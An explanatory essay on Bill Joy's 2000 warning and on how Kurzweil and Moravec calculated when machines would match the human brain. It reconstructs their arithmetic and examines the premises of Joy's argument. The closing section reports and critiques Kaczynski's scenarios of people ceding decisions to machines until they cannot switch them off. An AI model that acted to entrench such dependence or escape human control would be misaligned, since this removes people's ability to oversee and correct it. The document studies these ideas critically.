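# Bill Joy's Warning of 2000 and the Forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec

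## Who was Bill Joy, and what set off his alarm?

In April 2000 the American magazine *Wired* ran a long essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) and robotics could end the human species, and he asked scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Much of the future that frightened him came from two forecasters, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both expected machines to overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and neither thought this a reason to stop. All three men were on the bill of a symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, under the title *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*

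### An engineer from the mainstream

Joy made his name by writing software for other programmers. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he began sending his programs to people who had similar small computers. One was vi, a text editor still widely used decades later. Others grew into Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system. Demand for it was so high that Joy never finished his PhD. He went to work for Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency, putting the system on the internet. Berkeley Unix became the standard in education and research, according to the newspaper profile *Our Technological Future* (Dixon, 2000).

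In 1982 Joy left to co-found Sun. He helped design three microprocessor architectures there and worked on Java, a programming language for software that can run on many kinds of machine. He became chief scientist in 1998, and *Fortune* magazine called him "The Edison of the Internet". The next year the National Academy of Engineering and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him.

This record explains most of the attention the essay got. The internet boom was at its height in the spring of 2000. Few people had done more than Joy to build the technology behind it, and he had no obvious reason to want it slowed down. Readers who would have dismissed the same argument from an environmentalist had to wonder why Sun's chief scientist was making it. Dixon mentions a comparison with Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. *The Invisible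 Future*, a reply to the essay, also refers to Einstein and Oppenheimer, and grants that Joy is "clearly no Luddite". Tenner (2001), in *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, observed that new technology had always attracted both utopians and prophets of catastrophe, and that the novelty was "the note of alarm among the leaders of change".

But Joy's expertise in processors, networks and operating systems did not extend to machine intelligence. By his own account, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine when he designed software or chips, and the prospect of one had always seemed very far off to him. He relied on other people to judge whether such machines were coming, so it matters a good deal who they were.

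### Drexler and the conference of 1989

Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, but he had encountered much of its subject more than ten years earlier, in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler, the chief promoter of nanotechnology, described a future in which molecular machines would make almost everything cheap and almost every disease curable. By 1990 he was a visiting scholar in computer science at Stanford and president of the Foresight Institute, according to *Nanotechnology* (1990), Iowa State University's notice for a lecture he gave.

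Drexler's vision centres on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would build objects by putting atoms and molecules in place one after another. The Foresight Institute's retrospective *1989* describes a design he presented that year for a device that could make virtually any chemically stable structure, with a typical positioning error below 0.04 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. An assembler could also make another assembler, so the number of machines could keep doubling without anyone building a factory. This would make production cheap, but it would be dangerous if nobody could stop the copying.

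Drexler and Christine Peterson were among the founders of the Foresight Institute, which set out in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology and other expected technologies. The wider circle of enthusiasts around it included transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The Extropians were the transhumanists who gathered around Max More's magazine *Extropy*, first published in 1988, and around his Extropy Institute and its mailing list. Both groups adopted Drexler's vision, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), and their literature often linked nanotechnology with artificial intelligence. Foresight's public overlapped with theirs, but people could attend its meetings without sharing transhumanist goals such as living for ever.

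Drexler chaired the institute's first conference in October 1989. Merkle (1989), in *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, had announced it that summer as an invitation-only meeting of about 150 people, mostly scientists and technologists. Most of the sessions moved from Stanford to a Palo Alto hotel after an earthquake struck the Bay Area ten days before the opening. Researchers came from IBM, AT&T Bell Labs and MIT. Joy, then Sun's vice president for research and development, spoke on the Saturday evening. The programme in Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* lists his talk as "What could we do with a trillion processors?", but Joy cites it as "The Future of Computation".

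Joy remembers the talk as an early warning. By his own account, he told the audience, "We can't simply do our science and not worry about these ethical issues." Other accounts are more optimistic. In the conference report in Cryonics (1990), a magazine about freezing people for future revival, Joy explains that so much computing power would help people model the world and so make better decisions. The Foresight Institute retrospective adds that he admitted he had trouble imagining what anyone would do with a trillion processors. He may well have said all of this, since a one-paragraph summary leaves out asides. Still, ethics can hardly have been listeners' main impression, and Joy concedes that Drexler's book had given him a sense of calm at the time. When he explained nanotechnology to newcomers, he liked to assign them the task of using it to create a vampire, with extra credit for an antidote.

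When Joy spoke at the conference, nine years before his alarm, its organisers already treated runaway replication as a problem to solve. The next day Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, spoke on how to control artificial systems that copy themselves. He argued that designers had to rule out unchecked replication and mutation, and that regulation seemed essential to stop irresponsible or malicious people from adding dangerous capabilities.

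Then he put the matter aside. Physicists he talked to convinced him that nanotechnology might not work at all, or at least not soon. He moved to Colorado and worked on the internet software that became Java and Jini.

### The bar at Lake Tahoe

A conversation in the autumn of 1998 brought Joy back to it. He and Kurzweil were both speaking at Telecosm, a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder at Lake Tahoe. Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind and a line of music synthesizers. In *Kurzweil debate on consciousness* (2017), the moderator also mentions his National Medal of Technology, which President Clinton presented to him in 1999. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which came out soon after the conference, predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence and that people would merge with them.

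Kurzweil had also appeared on a panel with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. In *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Dembski (2021) recalls moderating the discussion of the book. Joy missed the discussion, but he was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar afterwards when Kurzweil came over and resumed his argument with Searle. Kurzweil maintained that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would turn into robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious.

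Joy had heard such talk before and, he writes, "had always felt sentient robots were in the realm of science fiction". He changed his mind mostly because of who was speaking, a man he respected, who had many working inventions and gave a strong argument that such robots were near. Searle's objection would not have reassured Joy much even if he had accepted it, because a machine could displace people without being conscious.

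Kurzweil tells his side of the same story in *The 21st Century*. He says Merkle and two other nanotechnology researchers had been chiding him for that conversation because it "started Bill on a course that he's still on".

In the bar Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of the book. Joy thought it described a utopia and understated the chance of a bad outcome. The passage that troubled him most describes how people might drift into such dependence on intelligent machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. The reader learns only on the next page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Kurzweil, though an optimist, had deliberately dealt with the dangers because critics had faulted an earlier book of his for neglecting them.

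Joy began handing the book to friends and watching their reaction when they learned whose words they had read. Around the same time, he came across Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Moravec had written his doctoral thesis at Stanford on a robot that navigated by television camera, and had worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute since 1980. He expected robots to eventually succeed the human species, much as northern mammals displaced South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents. Joy began showing his friends passages from Moravec as well.

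Next he flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, the co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation, which had built a very powerful parallel supercomputer. Joy respected no one's knowledge of computing and physics more than Hillis's. Joy went through his passages, and Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This surprised Joy, though perhaps it shouldn't have, since Kurzweil's book quotes Hillis as ready to take a body of silicon if it would let him live to 200. Apart from Searle, nobody in this part of Joy's account disputes that the machines are coming, and Hillis didn't mind that they were.

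### Hasslacher's news, and Drexler again

Joy still had one technical reason for doubt, which came from his own field. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. People often use the term loosely for the growth of computing power, which Moravec measured in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Joy was already used to extrapolating exponential growth. His own rule, from 1983, was that the peak speed of computers in MIPS doubles every year. In a 1989 radio interview, Fresh Air's *Computer scientist Bill Joy*, he imagined a "2001 computer" the size of a sugar cube, 128,000 times as fast as the machines of the day and with room for the equivalent of 300,000 books. Seventeen yearly doublings give a factor of about 131,000, so he seems to have applied his rule starting from the mid-1980s.

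Until 1999, Joy doubted that computers would keep improving at the pace of Moore's law. He thought that chips might reach physical limits around 2010, and he saw no replacement that was sure to arrive in time. That summer Brosl Hasslacher, a physicist who had helped introduce him to chaos theory in the early 1980s, told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Molecular electronics uses single molecules as switches, which are far smaller than the transistors printed on silicon. Joy now concluded that progress could keep pace with Moore's law for another 30 years. He wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build large numbers of machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

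That figure depends on a doubling every 18 months, the fast end of the range, which gives 20 doublings in 30 years and a factor of about a million. Doubling every 24 months gives 15 doublings and a factor of only about 33,000.

Hasslacher's news removed both of Joy's old reasons for calm. Joy could now expect the computing power that Kurzweil and Moravec had assumed, and nanotechnology looked feasible after all. He went back to *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its lengthy section on dangers. Drexler had described tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Joy now found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive and judged the danger to be much greater than Drexler had. Drexler, who did most to promote the technology, had published the warning in the 1980s, and Joy had read it then, but he took it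 to heart only once he believed that the machines could work.

Sun had some connection with Drexler's Foresight Institute. *The Seventh Foresight Conference* (1999), the institute's web page for a meeting that October, profiles both Sun, which by then had over $8 billion in revenues and operations in 150 countries, and Zyvex, a small firm that existed to develop an assembler. Both companies were presumably sponsors, though Joy himself may not have been involved.

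Joy made the core of his case on 2 October 1999, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences at the induction of its new members (Joy 2000, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*). He told them to expect computers a million times more powerful by 2029, and quite possibly artificial intelligences beyond our own within the century. He said the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because they would be small and portable enough for a few people to misuse. He referred his audience to novels and films about the dangers, and to nonfiction by Drexler, Kurzweil, Moravec and Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology. Under an agreement with *Wired*, the academy could not print the talk until the magazine had published the expanded version. After that, Joy kept giving talks and writing follow-up articles, at least one a week by Dixon's count.

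### Did he get there on his own?

How Joy became alarmed is relevant to a dispute about where the fear of advanced AI came from. On one account, it began among transhumanists and spread to mainstream technologists. On the other, which may be called independent convergence, separate groups developed the same fear on their own.

Joy got the prospect of intelligent robots from Kurzweil and Moravec, and that of runaway replicators from Drexler. These ideas were already familiar to the Extropians. Mike Linksvayer, a member of their mailing list, heard Kurzweil speak and recommended *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to people new to the subject, though he would probably not read it himself. Joy disliked the merger with machines that Kurzweil offered, and he had his own reasons for concern, above all a career spent trying to make software reliable without succeeding. It is unclear whether he reached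 his fear independently, as a mainstream engineer, or borrowed the forecast from enthusiasts and added only the fear.

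## What did Kurzweil and Moravec predict, and how did they calculate it?

The case for Joy's alarm depends heavily on how well Kurzweil and Moravec had worked out their forecasts. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain, calculated when an affordable computer would match it, and then argued that intelligence would follow. Anyone can redo the simple arithmetic in the first two steps, but the third is much harder to check, and the two men argued it quite differently.

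### Moravec starts from the eye

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how many computer instructions would match the work of nerve tissue by comparing the retina with programs that engineers had written to do a similar job for robots. The retina is a part of the brain that researchers can study easily and understand unusually well.

About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the rest of the brain. Each carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there. The retina seems to process about ten such million-point images a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes:

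1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on his choice to scale by size. He gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundred times less. He chose the more cautious measure, but the gap between the two results suggests how rough the method is.

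One of Moravec's two cross-checks used IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and took the closeness of their match as support for his estimate. This is not strong support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and any brain estimate above 3 million MIPS would fit the result if one assumed the right efficiency.

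He also checked his estimate of the brain's speed against its memory. He guessed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores one byte, which makes 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS of speed, so this figure is consistent with his speed estimate.

Moravec used computer prices to turn the estimate into a date. The largest supercomputers of 1998 already reached a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass the brain's level within a decade. But he argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial person when real people were plentiful, and that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months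 in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

### Kurzweil counts connections

Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, built his estimate up from single neurons. The brain has about 100 billion of them, each with about 1,000 connections to its neighbours, and each connection can make about 200 calculations a second:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

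He called this figure "conservatively high", since other estimates were lower by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

To estimate the date, Kurzweil started with chips designed for neural networks, which are programs that loosely imitate connected neurons. In 1997, $2,000 bought chips that did about 2 billion connection calculations a second. If that speed doubled every year, it would reach roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2020, after 23 doublings. An ordinary personal computer of 1998 did 150 million calculations a second and would need 27 doublings, reaching the same speed in 2025. Kurzweil preferred 2020 because he expected most computing by then to use neural networks. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010.

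Kurzweil derived the yearly doubling of computing power from two gains. He took Moore's law to mean that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and that each transistor also becomes twice as fast in that time. For a task that can use all the transistors at once, useful power then quadruples every two years, or doubles every year. Neural calculations suit this well because they can run in parallel. Ordinary software often has to run step by step and gains less from extra transistors, but Kurzweil assumed the same yearly doubling for the personal computer.

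### What a factor of 200 does to the date

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, if one of Kurzweil's calculations counts as one instruction. Much of the gap is because they counted different things. Kurzweil counted the signals that the brain's connections handle, while Moravec estimated how many instructions a very efficient program would need to do the same job as a patch of tissue. Moravec's figure allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He admitted this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

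A factor of 200 is between seven doublings (128) and eight (256). The number of years this adds depends on the doubling time. The table below applies three doubling times to both estimates, starting from a personal computer of 100 MIPS in 1997, which is roughly the level that *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives.

| Doubling time | Moravec's estimate (100 million MIPS) | Kurzweil's estimate (20 billion MIPS) |
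|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2025 |
| 18 months | 2027 | 2038 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2052 |

Moravec's date is consistent with his estimate and a doubling about every 18 months. Kurzweil's estimate was much higher, but he still reached 2020 to 2025 because he assumed a doubling every year for more than two decades. Their dates are similar partly because Kurzweil's faster doubling offset his higher estimate.

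Kurzweil did not worry much about errors in his brain estimate. He told an audience in 2000 that even an error of a factor of a billion would shift his forecast by only a quarter of a century. A billion is about 30 doublings, so he was assuming one every ten months. With a doubling every two years, the same error would shift the forecast by 60 years. The forecasts can be roughly right despite a bad estimate of the brain, but only if computing power keeps growing very fast.

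### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by about 2020, when the insulators in transistors would be only a few atoms thick, so he needed another reason why computing power should keep doubling. He relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up." He meant that the interval between important events in a process keeps getting shorter.

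The law applies to evolutionary processes, and Kurzweil defined "order" in it as information that fits a purpose, such as survival for living things. An evolutionary process builds on the order it has already produced, so each advance makes the next one easier. It also draws new options from the disorder around it. Kurzweil considered both the order and the disorder practically unlimited as resources. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expected it to speed up in the same way.

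Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 computing machines from 1900 to 1998, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies, which were mechanical devices, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Growth continued through every change, and the curve bends slightly upwards. According to Kurzweil, the doubling time fell from three years at the start of the century to one year at the end. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, so he saw no reason why the end of Moore's law should stop the trend. The next technology might be chips with many layers, or circuits made from carbon nanotubes, which are tiny tubes of carbon atoms.

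The chart is good evidence that the growth began long before Moore's law, but weaker evidence for a doubling every year until 2020 and beyond. Its earliest point is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage never finished and Kurzweil dated to 1900 as an estimate. Kurzweil's data show about 40 doublings in the 90 years from the tabulator of 1908 to the personal computer of 1998, or one every 27 months. At that rate, the ordinary personal computer would reach his figure for the brain around 2059 instead of 2025. The yearly rate appears in the last stretch, from 1993 to 1998. Kurzweil could fairly reply that an average ignores the acceleration he is arguing for, but his dates require the fastest pace on the chart to last for another quarter of a century.

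He also mentions a rival explanation from Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who considered Moore's law a set of industry expectations and goals. In that case the growth would last only as long as companies could find and afford the improvements.

Moravec also distrusted predictions that progress in chips would stop, though he did not rely on a universal law. Engineers had written many such warnings in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip approached 3 micrometres. Progress then sped up, helped by solutions that had existed in research laboratories for years. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, he expected the same to happen again. He saw a possible solution in a new kind of switch that uses the wave-like behaviour of electrons, which disrupts conventional transistors at very small sizes.

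### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil's book describes the world at four dates in the coming century.

| Year | What $1,000 of computing can do | Life with machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About a trillion calculations per second | People wear computers in clothing and jewellery and commonly use translating telephones. Most routine business transactions take place between a person and a virtual personality. |
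| 2019 | Roughly match one human brain | Glasses and contact lenses display virtual reality. People talk and gesture to computers, and some begin relationships with automated personalities. |
| 2029 | Match about 1,000 human brains | Implants improve sight, hearing, memory and reasoning. Machines claim to be conscious, and most people accept the claim. |
| 2099 | Far exceed all human brains combined | No clear distinction remains between humans and computers. Software-based humans vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons. |

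The figures for computing power follow from the yearly doubling. Ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000, so if $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2020, it buys 1,000 brains' worth in 2030 and a trillion in 2060. By 2099, a penny would buy a billion times the computing capacity of all the human brains on Earth.

The predictions about daily life don't follow from the doubling in the same way. Faster chips make a translating telephone more likely, but someone still has to work out how to make it translate. No calculation shows that most people will believe a machine that claims to be conscious. To support these predictions, Kurzweil needed to argue that computing power would produce intelligence.

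### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil acknowledged that a computer with the capacity of the brain would not automatically be as flexible as a person, because the software was equally important. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he remarked that many observers accepted his forecast for hardware, but that the software was "more controversial".

Kurzweil's main solution was to copy the brain. Researchers would freeze the brain of someone who had just died, or who was about to die and had agreed to the procedure. They would scan one very thin layer, scrape it away and scan the next, until they had a three-dimensional model of all the wiring. Kurzweil thought this was essentially feasible already, though much too slow for a whole brain. He expected later scanners to map the brains of living people without harming them. He claimed that magnetic resonance imaging could already show the bodies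 of individual neurons, and that within a decade it would show nerve fibres a hundredth of a millimetre wide.

Engineers could then use the scans to learn the brain's methods and build them into machines. The company Synaptics had already done this on a small scale, with a vision chip that copied the early stages of visual processing. Engineers could also copy a whole brain. Kurzweil (2000) maintained that they would need to understand its local processes, such as how neurons affect one another, but not necessarily how the whole brain works. If someone scanned Kurzweil's brain and recreated it in a computer in 2035, he said, the result would act as if it were Ray Kurzweil.

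This plan could fail if neurons are much more complicated than the simple versions in computer models. Kurzweil tried to rule that out with another estimate. An expert knows about 50,000 to 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in a field, such as positions in chess. He multiplied this by 1,000 to include common sense and everyday skills, which gave about 100 million chunks. The brain's 100 trillion connections work out to about a million per chunk. Computer models could store a chunk such as a face with only about 1,000 connections, so the brain seemed to have far more than it needed. This makes it plausible that simple neurons are enough, although nobody had checked whether a chunk in a computer model holds as much as one in a brain.

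Kurzweil saw another route, in which programmers could train large neural networks to understand language and then let computers read the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. He expected computers to be able to read on their own and understand what they read by the second decade of the twenty-first century.

Moravec thought that the software would come as researchers got faster computers. He argued that artificial intelligence had made little progress since 1960, despite enormous improvements in computers, because its researchers had not benefited from them. In the mid-1960s they had $10 million supercomputers, but their budgets shrank as computers became cheaper, and by the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations. For 30 years, the power available to a single program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brainpower. After 1990 it doubled every year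 and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs soon began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country.

He also listed what machines could do at each level of power. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in a cluttered scene. The pattern is real, but his data stop there, and he had to extend it by another factor of 10,000 to reach the brain's place on his scale. The examples also all come from computer vision, and abstract reasoning might not improve with computing power in the same way.

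For the rest of the way, Moravec counted on the market. He explained the plan at Stanford in April 2000. Robots of the time could run on 1,000 MIPS, about the level of a guppy, and this was just enough for them to build three-dimensional maps of their surroundings. Factories would buy such robots first. Before 2010, households would get a vacuum cleaner that could explore a home and clean it without supervision. Sales would pay for better machines, and these would lead to four generations of general-purpose robots:

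- The first, perhaps as early as 2010, would have abilities comparable to a lizard's and would run separate programs for simple chores.
- The second, about ten years later, would be comparable to a mouse. It could adjust its behaviour after good and bad results.
- The third, at the level of a monkey, would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world. The simulation would include how people feel about things, so that the robot could avoid upsetting them.
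- The fourth would be able to reason about abstract matters and would reach the human level, for which Moravec's estimate is 100 million MIPS.

Moravec expected the whole development to take 30 or 40 years, which puts the fourth generation of robots between 2030 and 2040. He expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030, so he was allowing the industry up to a decade to make use of that power.

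Kurzweil planned to copy the human brain, so nobody would have to invent intelligence from scratch, but his plan would produce little of commercial value until brain scanning was very good. Moravec's robots would earn money at every stage, but he had no design for the later generations. He simply expected engineers to find the right programs once computers powerful enough to run them became affordable.

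### Successors or a merger

The two men also disagreed about what would become of people. Moravec thought of robots as humanity's descendants and called his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the 1998 paper, he compared the growing abilities of computers to a flood. The flood had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the highest peaks within another half century, by which he meant everyday skills such as moving about and dealing with other people. He suggested that people build arks and "adopt a seafaring life".

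Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with machines before machines could surpass them. People would first accept implants to treat illness, as some patients with Parkinson's disease already had, and later to improve healthy brains. Each step would be small and attractive. Well before the end of the 21st century, people would transfer their whole minds to computers, and could then survive any accident if they had kept a recent backup.

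Merging with machines is less different from being replaced by them than it sounds. Kurzweil also believed that the more technologically advanced civilisation always wins, and he gave the Neanderthals and the indigenous peoples of the Americas as examples of those who lost. Merging was his way to end up on the winning side. In his 2099, people who refuse implants still exist, but they cannot take a meaningful part in conversations with those who have them. Moravec did not rule out that people could transfer their minds to machines, and at Stanford he mentioned this as one way to escape engineered diseases.

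Neither man believed that anyone could stop the process. Both thought competition between companies would drive it on, and Kurzweil added, half joking, that the law of accelerating returns made a halt impossible. Joy, who did not want to become a machine, considered the two outcomes almost equally bad.

### How independent were the two books?

Kurzweil's endnotes show that he and Moravec were only partly independent in reaching the same conclusion. The organisers of the Stanford symposium had announced that the two came out "independently" with their books, which would make the conclusion more credible if it were fully true.

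Moravec's influence on Kurzweil is clearest in Kurzweil's chart of computing power. He lists about 20 sources for it, including *Mind Children* and a file of computer data on Moravec's website. That file was in the same web directory as Moravec's preview of the chapter on computing power in his new book, *Robot*. The preview has a very similar chart, with 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and a curve that also bends upwards. Kurzweil also writes that he, Moravec and David Waltz of the Japanese company NEC were among those who noticed in the 1980s that the growth of computing power began before the integrated circuit. He recommends *Mind Children* for further reading on the subject and cites it again in his chapter on bodies. In the notes to the chapter that contains his brain estimate, he writes that Moravec "is likely to make this argument" in *Robot*, which had not yet come out.

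There is less sign that Kurzweil influenced Moravec. Moravec's 1998 paper lists only two references, a survey of tiny electronic devices and his own forthcoming book. At Stanford, however, he said that Kurzweil had already covered nearly everything he would have said himself, except the best route to machine intelligence.

Kurzweil had discussed the growth of computing in his own 1990 book, and he estimated the brain's power by a different method from Moravec's and got a very different number. But both forecasts depend most on how fast computing power grows, and on that point the two men shared data and knew each other's arguments. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would have been.

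Moravec also had a link to the transhumanists, having published his paper in March 1998 in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism* (later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom announced the issue on the Extropians' mailing list and, in the same message, invited readers to join the World Transhumanist Association (Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*).

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon artificial intelligence might arrive. But he complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections, and that the paper read like a chapter from a popular book.

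Moravec is hard to classify as either a mainstream technologist or a transhumanist, because he worked at a mainstream university but published an article in a transhumanist journal. Transhumanists had already been discussing the central calculation in *Robot* for months when Joy came across the book.

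## What did Joy argue, and where did each premise come from?

Joy's essay reads like a memoir. It moves from the hotel bar at Lake Tahoe to the science fiction of his childhood, the making of the atomic bomb and his grandmother's views on antibiotics, and the argument comes in pieces along the way. Put in order, the pieces amount to seven premises:

1. By 2030, people will be able to build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.
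2. That much power will make intelligent robots possible.
3. Intelligent robots will displace human beings.
4. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, in Joy's abbreviation) all produce things that can copy themselves, so a single accident or attack can spread without limit.
5. Individuals and small groups will be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.
6. Neither defensive technology nor escape into space will protect people in time.
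7. People who have thought about the odds of extinction already find them uncomfortably high.

Joy concludes from these premises that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies, a proposal he calls relinquishment. He took most of them from others and usually named his sources. He also had his own grounds for some premises, but almost none for the claim that intelligent robots would be possible by 2030.

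### Computers a million times as powerful

Joy says he learned about molecular electronics from Hasslacher and from Mark Reed, an electrical engineer and device physicist. He knew Moore's law first-hand from helping to design three chip architectures, SPARC, picoJava and MAJC. His factor of a million is about 20 doublings, one every 18 months (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

Joy calls a millionfold increase in computer power enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". That matches Moravec's estimate. His December 2000 article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* says the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak to do the job of a human brain. But the increase falls short of Kurzweil's estimate that a brain requires 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The personal computer of 1998 in his book did 150 million, and a million times that is 1.5 × 10¹⁴, less than a hundredth of the requirement.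 Closing the gap would take about seven more doublings, or ten years at Joy's pace, though starting from the somewhat faster computers of 2000 would shorten the wait by a few years. Joy treats the two forecasts as one, although their estimates of the power needed differ by more than the margin in his projection.

Joy also concludes more from Hasslacher's news than it supports. Hasslacher told him that circuits with molecular switches had become practical. Joy then predicts that the breakthrough to assemblers, Drexler's molecular building machines, was "quite likely within the next 20 years". He reasons that molecular electronics would become enormously lucrative within the decade and that the profits would draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology. That may be a fair guess about money, but a molecule that switches a current is very different from a machine that picks up atoms and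 puts them in place, so progress with the switches is weak evidence that anyone could build the machine.

### From computing power to intelligent robots

Joy spends very little time on whether powerful computers would be intelligent. He asks how soon someone could build an intelligent robot and answers that the coming advances in computing power "seem to make it possible by 2030". For everything else he relies on Kurzweil and Moravec. Kurzweil planned to produce the software by copying the brain, and Moravec planned to develop it through successive generations of commercial robots, but Joy doesn't examine whether either plan would work. When he discusses moving human minds into machines, he asks whether the result would still be human.

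Joy's experience with fragile, unthinking programs had suggested that intelligent machines were far off. The new hardware estimate changed his mind about the date but gave him no new information about software.

*Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply by a nanotechnology enthusiast who had worked in artificial intelligence, credits Drexler with the observation that predicting new engineering is fairly safe, whereas nobody can predict new science. Understanding intelligence would be new science, but building an exact copy of a person, atom by atom, would only be engineering, however difficult. On this view, Joy's forecast for computers is safer than his forecast for robots, unless something like Kurzweil's copying works. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of Moravec's book for an association of applied mathematicians, likewise found little in the history of artificial intelligence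 to support the claim that robots would inherit the earth.

Joy does have a partial answer. He suggests that people should proceed with great caution if their own extinction is "a likely, or even possible, outcome" of their work. By that standard, he doesn't need to show that robots will arrive by 2030, only that nobody can rule it out. That is hard to deny, given how little anyone knew about what intelligence requires. But Joy wanted people to give up whole lines of research, and a bare possibility supports that much less well than it supports caution.

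### Marsupials and domestic animals

To support the claim that robots would displace people, Joy quotes two long passages. One is by Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Joy had found in Kurzweil's book, and the other is from Moravec's *Robot*. Joy thought the passages supported each other, though they describe different ways people could be displaced.

Kaczynski asks the reader to assume that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, so his passage can't support the forecast that they will. He then considers two cases. In one, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, though nobody hands over power on purpose and no machine seizes it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any person to make, and people can't switch the machines off because they couldn't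 survive without them.

In Kaczynski's other case, a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs the labour of the masses. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of well-meaning liberals might look after everyone, give them wholesome hobbies, and treat or re-engineer those who were still dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people in that last society might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

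Joy "saw some merit in the reasoning" in Kaczynski's passage. He connects it to the unintended consequences of complex systems and gives two examples: the overuse of antibiotics produced resistant bacteria, and the attempt to eliminate malarial mosquitoes with DDT produced resistant mosquitoes. These examples show that interventions can backfire, but the weak point in Kaczynski's passage is the step from dependence to harm. People already depend on systems they couldn't safely turn off, such as the electricity supply, and mostly benefit from them. Dependence becomes dangerous if the machines' decisions stop serving the people who rely on them. Kaczynski gives no reason to expect this and says only that nobody can guess how such machines would behave.

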